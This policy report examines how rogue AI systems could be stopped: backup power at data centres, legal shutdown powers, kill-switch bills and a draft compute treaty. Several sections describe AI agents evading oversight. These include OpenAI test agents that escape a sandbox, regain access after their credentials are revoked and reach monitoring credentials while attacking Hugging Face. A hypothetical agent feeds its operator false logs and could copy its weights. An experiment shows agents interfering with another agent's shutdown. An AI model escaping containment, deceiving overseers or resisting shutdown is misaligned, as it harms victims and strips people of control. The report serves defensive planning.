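Engineers design data centres to keep working when the grid fails. NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes how they do this in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the voltage drops, batteries immediately supply the computers until a backup generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Data centres commonly store enough fuel to run their generators for a day or more.

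Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Both happened in northern Virginia, on 10 July 2024 and 22 July 2026, and they are the best-documented events of this kind. In the first, a failed part on a transmission line caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts in total switched to backup power. Many had equipment that disconnects from the grid after three disturbances within a minute and must be reconnected by hand, so about 1,260 megawatts of demand did not return to the grid for hours.

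The 2026 event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a transmission line out of service, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts left the grid in two waves. That was nearly 4 per cent of all demand on the grid that PJM operates in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. PJM also lists an event of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs data-centre power systems, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that in such a transfer "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

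In these events the data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid, and no utility was trying to shut them down. A utility that cut off a data centre would probably trigger the same switch to batteries and generators. To prevent that, somebody would have to disable the backup power on site, and anyone with that much access to the building could switch off the servers instead.

Some data centres hardly depend on the grid. According to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026), Caterpillar is installing four gigawatts of gas generators for a single campus in Utah, more than the city of Austin, Texas, uses. If a campus runs on its own gas plant, an electric utility cannot cut its power, but the authorities could try to interrupt its gas supply.

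The federal government has used data centres' backup power during heat waves. On 18 May 2026 the Department of Energy authorised PJM to call on backup generation at data centres and other large facilities (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic*, 2026). A similar order ran from 30 June to 3 July and covered standby generators, directly connected power plants and batteries (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026). The department issued another on 14 July (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). PJM could use the backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid emergency.

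These orders relieve the grid by letting a grid operator switch data centres to their own generators at short notice, so the computers keep running. If PJM gave the same instruction during an AI emergency, it would not take any computing power away from a rogue agent. The orders do give PJM a way to pass instructions through the local electricity companies, which could be useful in an emergency plan that also covered the generators.

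Cutting off a large data centre can also disturb the grid. When demand suddenly falls, frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment. On 22 July 2026, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which caused the second wave. PJM had to reduce generation quickly, though it restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no major problems. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone draws about 1,250 megawatts, nearly as much as the data centres that disconnected from the grid in 2024. A grid operator could probably cope with losing one such site, especially with warning, but disconnecting several at once would be risky.

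Sites that only train models are less certain to have backup power. Generators and batteries for a gigawatt of chips are expensive, and a developer can resume training after a power cut, so some owners may not buy them. Cutting the power might therefore work best against training, where a fast shutdown is usually least important.

### Stopping training and stopping a service

Developers regularly save the state of a training run, including the weights and the settings needed to continue. If they save it every hour, interrupting a 100-day run loses at most an hour's work, or 0.04 per cent of the total. Officials who stop a run because of a false alarm can therefore let the developer continue with little lost work. However, the run can also resume on any sufficiently large cluster that has the saved files. To keep it stopped, the authorities would have to control the files or watch the clusters.

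Switching off a small group of chips can halt an ordinary training run until the operator restarts it without them. If the developer uses Decoupled DiLoCo, an inspector would have to switch off either every group of chips or the program that combines their work to halt training.

A public AI service is designed to survive the loss of a data centre. Its operator runs many copies of the model at several sites, and if one site fails, software sends customers' requests to the others. A power cut at one site might not interrupt the service for long. As Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." However, the developer can stop all the copies it controls through the software that manages them. Shutting down the model is therefore a better way to stop a service than shutting down a facility, which suits a training run at one site.

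Copies that are independent of the developer are much harder to stop. Suppose an agent has set up 20 copies of itself, each at a different site, and the authorities have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If finding one copy doesn't affect the chance of finding another, they have only a 36 per cent chance of finding all of them (0.95²⁰). Any copy they miss could make more. Stopping 19 of the 20 is still useful if the harm depends on how much the agent can do at once, but not if one copy is enough to cause it.

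### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They are more concerned about a moderately dangerous system running on machines that the authorities can identify. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a model whose weights are not public from a frontier developer and fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on capacity it leases in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' computers.

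Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Suppose a hospital discovers the intrusion and traces it to the data centre. The hospital can revoke the credentials it knows the agent has used, but every other victim has to do the same. If there were 300 victims and each had a 99 per cent chance of removing all the agent's access, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). The agent has also created credentials under the firm's verified billing account, which make its activity look like a paying customer's.

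The developer can do little to stop the agent. It licensed the model under terms that restrict what the firm may build, but it does not control the fine-tuned agent or the machines that run it. Stopping every copy on its own servers would greatly harm its customers, and the agent would keep running.

The data-centre operator is in a much better position. It knows which racks the firm leases and could cut their network cables, then switch them off, within minutes. But the operator is hard to persuade, because a stranger is asking it to disconnect a customer who pays on time and reports no problem. The firm could resolve this by agreeing to the shutdown, but the false logs give it reason to think that the hospital is mistaken.

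If the operator refuses, the authorities might get a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports a concern in the white paper that disconnecting a data centre this way could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The weights can be copied over a fast connection in 13 minutes, so even an unusually quick court would be too slow if the agent could reach its own weights and had somewhere to send them. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that disconnection is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

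Cutting grid power to the building would be worse than switching off the racks in almost every respect. The generators would start, the agent would keep running, and a single mechanical fault could then take down the other tenants' systems. This example is therefore a much stronger argument for an agreed procedure for operators than for a power switch. The procedure could say what evidence an operator needs, whom it can call to confirm a request, and who pays if the request is wrong.

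### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' ability to break into computer systems. It ran the AI agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which could have stopped them at any time.

The agents got out through JFrog's Artifactory, a service that fetches and stores software packages. They then used an unsecured connection belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the main attack, according to Fortune (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's published timeline and the programmer Simon Willison's summary in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

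| Date in July 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Overloaded OpenAI's Artifactory service until it failed | |
| 8 | Regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access |
| 10 | Found and shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | |
| 13 | Attack on Hugging Face ended | |
| 16 | | Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it |
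| 19 | Found a flaw in a machine underlying their test environment | OpenAI identified the attack on Artifactory and began revoking affected credentials |
| 20 | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that its own agents were responsible |

Detection was the first step to fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were warning signs weeks before the breach. OpenAI noticed when Artifactory failed on 4 July but did not connect the failure with an attack on anyone else. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI asked it about possible effects, apparently without suspecting its own agents.

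Revoking credentials also failed the first time. On 8 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, which removed their known access but not the route they had used. The same day, the agents found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. An agent also rebuilt the message board where the agents coordinated their work, using a method that required no credentials.

The agents then gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours and ran their own code on 41 production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, so the agents might have been able to interfere with the system meant to detect them.

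When OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help revoke the compromised credentials, Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face, the victim, therefore seems to have done more than OpenAI, the developer, to end the agents' access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's agents found another flaw on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, so they were evidently still active then.

Shutting down the model would probably have stopped the attack at any point, without anyone having to close a data centre, disconnect a network by force or cut the power. There seems to be no report that the agents copied the model's weights, so they would have depended on OpenAI's machines throughout. But a faster kill switch would not have helped, because OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

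The account of OpenAI's response depends heavily on OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the earliest warning signs or OpenAI's response after 16 July, which would be more useful to anyone planning for the next emergency.

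### A system that has spread

The ladder assumes that the authorities know, or can find out, where the system is running. In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues discuss what to do if the location is unknown. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that is confined to data centres, and they judge controls at that level, including kill switches for chips, to be technically ready. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread to personal computers.

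Investigators would first have to find the system. They might trace its network addresses or recognise text it has written, perhaps by a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's output. Ideally, this would lead them to a few data centres, but the system could be running on a botnet, a network of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge. Barnett and colleagues accept that finding every copy of the system could be effectively impossible.

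Some shutdown proposals also include measures to make it harder for a rogue system to spread. Cloud companies, banks and freelance websites could check that their customers are real people, making it harder for an AI system to rent chips or earn money. Security teams could look for weaknesses before the system finds them, and governments could tell people not to cooperate with it. These measures would take effect slowly, so they would have to be in place before an emergency. They would also do little to stop a system that uses stolen accounts.

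Another suggestion is to limit the damage without stopping the system. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have automatic circuit breakers that prevent a failure in one part from spreading to others. This is probably the most useful suggestion if nobody can find the system's copies, and it would also help against human attackers and ordinary accidents.

As last resorts, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and spreading cyber weapons that attack the system wherever it runs. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and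 a specialised "tool AI". He chose measures that a government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth might stop a running AI system, because its electromagnetic pulse could disable power lines and electronics over a very large area. The damage could extend to equipment that hospitals and water systems need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for an attack. Equipment that was shielded or outside the area would survive, so one explosion could not stop a system that had copies on several continents.

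A global internet shutdown would keep copies of an AI system from coordinating or reaching new victims, but each copy would keep running on its own machine and could resume its work when the connections returned. The shutdown would also cut off payments, most communications, and the people trying to find the copies. The internet has no central switch, so a government ordering the shutdown would need the help of many network operators or would have to sabotage the connections between them.

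A specialised AI that searches for copies of the rogue system would do less direct damage if it worked. But it would have to break into other people's computers, and do so better than the rogue system. The people who released it might then have to control both systems. If these are the best options once a system has spread, most of the effort should go into stopping it earlier, while it still depends on a few known machines.

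### Costs and preparation

A shutdown can hurt people who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. If the operator cuts power to the whole data center, a hospital that keeps its patient records there may have to work on paper until another site takes over. Firms may be unable to take orders or pay staff. A sudden loss of power can also destroy unsaved work and damage equipment. If the operator switches off only the racks running the dangerous system, most of these users won't notice.

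Shutting down a popular model would instead harm its users, even if their own computers are unaffected. These may include hospitals and firms all over the world that use it for routine work. The developer could reduce the harm by keeping an older model available, if the older model did not have the same problem. Customers could also arrange a second supplier, though many may not do so until an interruption has harmed them.

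The disruption a shutdown would cause affects how quickly people will act. An operator who isn't sure an agent is dangerous will hesitate to shut down a hospital's records system, but could disconnect one rack from the network without much worry. Officials therefore have good reason to prepare narrow measures, even for severe emergencies. They could disconnect the suspected machines first, investigate, and then decide whether to do more.

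There is little public evidence of such preparation. OpenAI has overhauled its response system since the attack on Hugging Face, but has not yet achieved its goal of fully autonomous shutdown. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. There seems to be no public record of a government rehearsing the forced shutdown of an AI data centre.

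Officials could rehearse a shutdown without interrupting any real service. A developer could run a harmless test agent on a few leased racks, give it credentials that the officials do not know about, and let them try to stop it. The officials could measure how long it took to identify the machines, reach the operator and confirm that every copy had stopped. They could also disconnect the racks from the grid to find out how long the batteries and generators would keep the agent running.

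Barnett and colleagues expect that governments may not take the danger seriously until an emergency has happened. In a plan they call the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments would first deal with the emergency and then monitor AI compute worldwide, possibly switching off some chips. People would therefore have to find the right data centres and operators during the crisis, without a monitoring system to help locate them.

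## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

Premise 7 is that somebody has the legal authority to stop the machines. The US government already has part of this authority. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models on the day the order arrived. However, it has no clear power to close a data centre quickly, and the bills before Congress would mostly give it power over companies that develop models rather than those that own the machines.

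### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the government's national security concern.

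The government had heard from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

US export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, but they also cover giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, and the June directive seems to have worked this way. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

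CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to reports cited in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig notes that the restriction could also extend to the many people who reach a model through another company's software, which sends requests to the model automatically. If Anthropic had already verified every user's citizenship, Americans could have kept using both models.

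The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on security protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

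The government did all this without having to find, inspect or enter a data centre. It only needed to know which company controlled the models, and that company obeyed. The letter would not have stopped a stolen copy, or an agent that had taken over Anthropic's own systems. Under the letter, Anthropic could also still let its American employees use the models.

Export law is a poor general basis for emergency shutdowns. If an American company lost control of an agent that only Americans could use, and the agent attacked a hospital in the same state, there might be no export to prohibit. Courts have a limited role because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

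The government can also ask companies to act voluntarily. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, and OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June sets up only voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Requests may be enough while companies want to stay on good terms with the government, but the government most needs an emergency power when a company refuses.

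### Why officials cannot quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues found that officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. They attribute this partly to practical obstacles, such as backup generators, and partly to legal and institutional uncertainty. They consider the courts the realistic route if private companies refuse to act. They describe the legal powers to force network companies to disconnect a site as ill-suited, untested or both.

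Federal electricity law is mainly meant to keep the power on. The Department of Energy's summer 2026 orders about data-centre generators relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the department order companies to generate and deliver electricity in emergencies such as shortages. Section 202(c) does not clearly allow the department to cut off a customer because of the software it runs. Section 215A gives the Secretary of Energy wider powers after the President declares a "grid security emergency", but only to protect the electricity system. Those powers might apply to an AI agent that attacked the grid, but probably not to one that extorted money from hospitals.

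States regulate the companies that deliver electricity to customers. These companies generally have a duty to serve, and may disconnect a customer only for reasons set out in their approved terms, such as unpaid bills or unsafe equipment. A governor could declare an emergency and order a utility to cut off a data centre, but if the governor's authority were doubtful, the utility would risk a lawsuit from the owner by complying. It might wait for a court to confirm the order.

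The law is no clearer on network connections. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. No president seems to have used this power against a data centre, and lawyers would dispute whether a rogue AI agent counted as a threat of war.

A president might order a shutdown without a statute, but the Supreme Court rejected a comparable attempt in 1952. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The owner of a closed data centre could cite that case, although a ruling in the owner's favour might come only after the emergency.

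A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. In 2011 the US Justice Department used such an order against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. It allowed a replacement server to send the infected machines a command to stop the malware.

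Coreflood is an encouraging precedent, but prosecutors had time to prepare and the malware could not plan a response. In the earlier example of an agent on leased machines, prosecutors would have to identify the data centre and persuade a judge to disconnect a firm whose own logs contained no sign of a problem. Even an order obtained in six hours would not help if the agent could copy its weights elsewhere in that time.

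Texas has gone further than federal law on disconnecting data centres. Its Senate Bill 6 of 2025 requires large electricity users that connect from 2026 onwards to have equipment that can disconnect them during a shortage. This equipment could be useful in an AI emergency, but the law lets officials use it only to protect the grid. In August 2026 Texas also paused grid connections, which slows the growth of capacity but does not turn off data centres already connected.

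### What the American proposals would change

The legal power to stop an AI system is often missing even when stopping it would be technically possible. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80 per cent had no "usable stop", as reported in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four-fifths of the incidents without one, which would be about 780, the missing part was legal, not technical. The count depends on what Perez considered usable, and many of these incidents were presumably much less serious than the emergencies discussed here.

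American politicians have proposed several ways to fill this gap:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who is covered | Who decides | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | An incident such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model that resists shutdown | Companies with large revenue from a model that was expensive to develop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Some users' access, or the whole model |
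| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate bill) | An AI system becomes uncontrollable | Companies that sell advanced models in the United States | The company | The company's own model |
| Frontier Act (House bill) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | AI developers | Secretary of Commerce | The company's AI development |
| California's executive order of 18 September 2026 | Not yet decided | Developers of frontier models | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

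The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, a few days after OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The draft is dated 13 July, before the attack was public knowledge, so it was not written in response.

The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of compute at cloud prices. Based on Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, $100 million buys about 10²⁶ FLOP. As chips become cheaper, the same money buys more operations, so the threshold in FLOP would rise while better algorithms made each operation more useful. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and could correct for this.

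Companies would be covered if they offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary could order any of these measures, as long as the response was proportionate. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and confirm that it had complied. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would not get direct access to the company's servers.

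Several of the bill's triggers do not require any harm. A "loss-of-control scenario", for example, is one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a coding assistant that deletes a file to make a test pass. The proportionality requirement would limit what the Secretary could order in such a case, but the limit is vague.

The triggers also exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might have ruled out the Hugging Face attack because the agents were being tested. Officials could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. The June order against Anthropic probably would not have met the bill's criteria, because a user who gets around a model's safeguards is misusing the model, and the model has not escaped control.

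The gap is larger for the agent on leased machines. The medium-sized firm that runs it probably earns less than $500 million a year from it, so the bill would not cover the firm. The bill would cover the frontier developer, but the developer cannot stop the agent. The data-centre operator could disconnect the agent within minutes, but the bill would probably not cover the operator either, because it only rents out space and does not offer an AI system. The Secretary might have clear evidence of a catastrophe but no power to order a shutdown by anyone able to carry it out. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary give emergency shutdown orders to data-centre operators and cloud companies too.

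Disobeying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about a seventh of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, so a very large company could afford to disobey for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and the company would probably find court enforcement harder to ignore.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington for review. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for an order.

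Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down a model with companies, so it would not help if a company refused. It would help if a company wanted to stop its model but had not built the means to do so. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

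The Frontier Act is the only one of the three bills described here that would clearly let the government stop the development of new models. According to WLRN, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The government could act before any harm occurred, but only if it proved that a catastrophe was imminent. That is difficult because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

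California's order does not yet give anyone the power to stop a model. It asks a panel of experts to consider a kill switch, two years after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required one, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). It also calls for ongoing independent checks that any shutdown mechanism works.

None of the federal bills seems to have become law. Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass his in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but The Indian Express described it as stalled in September. That month, News From The States reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the gravest AI risks before the November elections (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

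### Powers in other countries

The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to require the developer of a dangerous general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 75 times the highest daily fine under the Kill Switch Act.

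The European Commission's power is better suited to taking an unsafe model off the market than to stopping an agent that is already attacking somebody. The Commission may first evaluate the model and discuss its concerns with the developer, which could take weeks or months. The power also applies only to the European market, so an American company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in the United States.

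In the United Kingdom, legislators have proposed an amendment that would create a power to shut down AI. Ministers can already make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These regulations can prohibit activities or allow the government to take control of property, so they might cover a data centre. They expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week of receiving them.

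China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a service after serious violations. Its Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict communications in a region during a major security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Neither was written for an AI system that escapes control, but courts are probably less likely to delay the Chinese government than the American one. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the Chinese government cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

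### Objections and safeguards

A government that holds a shutdown power may use it against its opponents. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* warns that under the Kill Switch Act the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Public fear could also lead to hasty orders. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) reports that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

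The June order shows why this is a serious concern. Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict for most of the year. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after the two disagreed over using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a judge later threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, supplies Anthropic with chips but also develops competing models.

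None of this proves that the government or Amazon acted in bad faith, and the government lifted the order within three weeks. But outsiders cannot judge the government's reasons without seeing them. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. It still supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

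Published criteria are the best protection against this kind of abuse, because they let a company show that the government has treated a competitor differently. The Kill Switch Act lists its triggers, but some are too broad to give much protection, as in the case of the coding assistant. Congress could narrow them by requiring a threat of serious harm in every case. The bill would make the Secretary report each order to Congress, but non-public information obtained from companies would remain exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might learn little about why a model was shut down.

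A government could also use the power to silence critics. Millions of people use AI models to find information and write about politics, so withdrawing a model can restrict speech as well as commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after an incident, but could target individual users for reasons that don't involve a dangerous AI system. Removing this provision would do little to weaken an emergency response, since the Secretary could still act against accounts connected with the incident.

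Court review is the most important safeguard here, because a judge does not depend on the official who gave the order. In an emergency, the review would have to come after the shutdown, since an AI agent can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments. A government could normally get a court's approval before halting a training run, because a two-day delay is only 2 per cent of a 100-day run.

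An expiry date limits the damage from a hasty order, even if nobody challenges the order. If orders lapsed after 14 days, as temporary restraining orders do, the controls on Fable 5 would have ended four days earlier unless the government had renewed them. A model that is out of control would still be dangerous on the fifteenth day, so the government would need a way to extend the order. It should have to present new evidence each time, because renewal could otherwise become automatic.

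Shutdown orders also harm people who depend on the model. Anthropic says the June order affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people, though the company's other models stayed available. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should have to be able to move essential services to an older version or a backup system. The bill does not offer compensation for mistaken orders. A time limit would shorten the interruption but would not help anyone who needs a replacement within minutes.

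A kill switch could make people feel safer than they are. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that an AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives it memory and lets it act. The harness can be only 20 to 30 lines of code. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's. The government would then have to notify every company whose model the agent might use, or find the harness and stop it.

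AI agents may also interfere with a shutdown. Financial Express reports an experiment on 17 models in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of test runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. These controlled tests do not show that agents could prevent a real shutdown, but they are a reason not to accept a company's assurance that its switch works.

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act reply that reliable controls would make companies more willing to use AI. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the controls to brakes, which allow cars to go fast. That argument holds only if the controls work. Criteria, courts and time limits can make a shutdown order fairer, but they cannot ensure that a company is able to obey it. Only independent tests of the kind California proposes can show whether it is.

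## An international halt built on monitored data centres

Premise 8 is that governments can hold rival states to the same rule. No treaty limits AI compute, so the best available test of this premise is a proposed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like present methods. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

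Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and Thiergart mention an alternative in which the United States uses export controls and very strong security to stay far enough ahead to control frontier development through domestic law. They think this could work at least in the short term, though a six-month lead would leave little time.

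Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, and either country could overrule it.

### Limits on training

The draft sets its limits by the compute used for training:

| Training compute | Rule |
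|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is very low, at a five-hundredth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms make the same amount of training more effective. They compare the limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap ships they already had, although their draft would let developers keep their existing models.

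Anyone planning a training run between the two limits would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site. The run could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

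### Gathering the chips

Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. It would also cover clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which would make it harder to build an exempt cluster from slower chips with a lot of memory.

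Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the training limits, assuming that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their rated speed. They also proposed a timetable for bringing the clusters under monitoring:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
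| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100e would usually have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. A hospital with 24 H100s, for example, would have to send them away. Owners would need the technical body's approval to move chips again, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

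The timetable conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. Two years is more realistic for the smallest clusters, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters with fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. Starting with the largest sites would still bring most of the world's compute under monitoring quickly.

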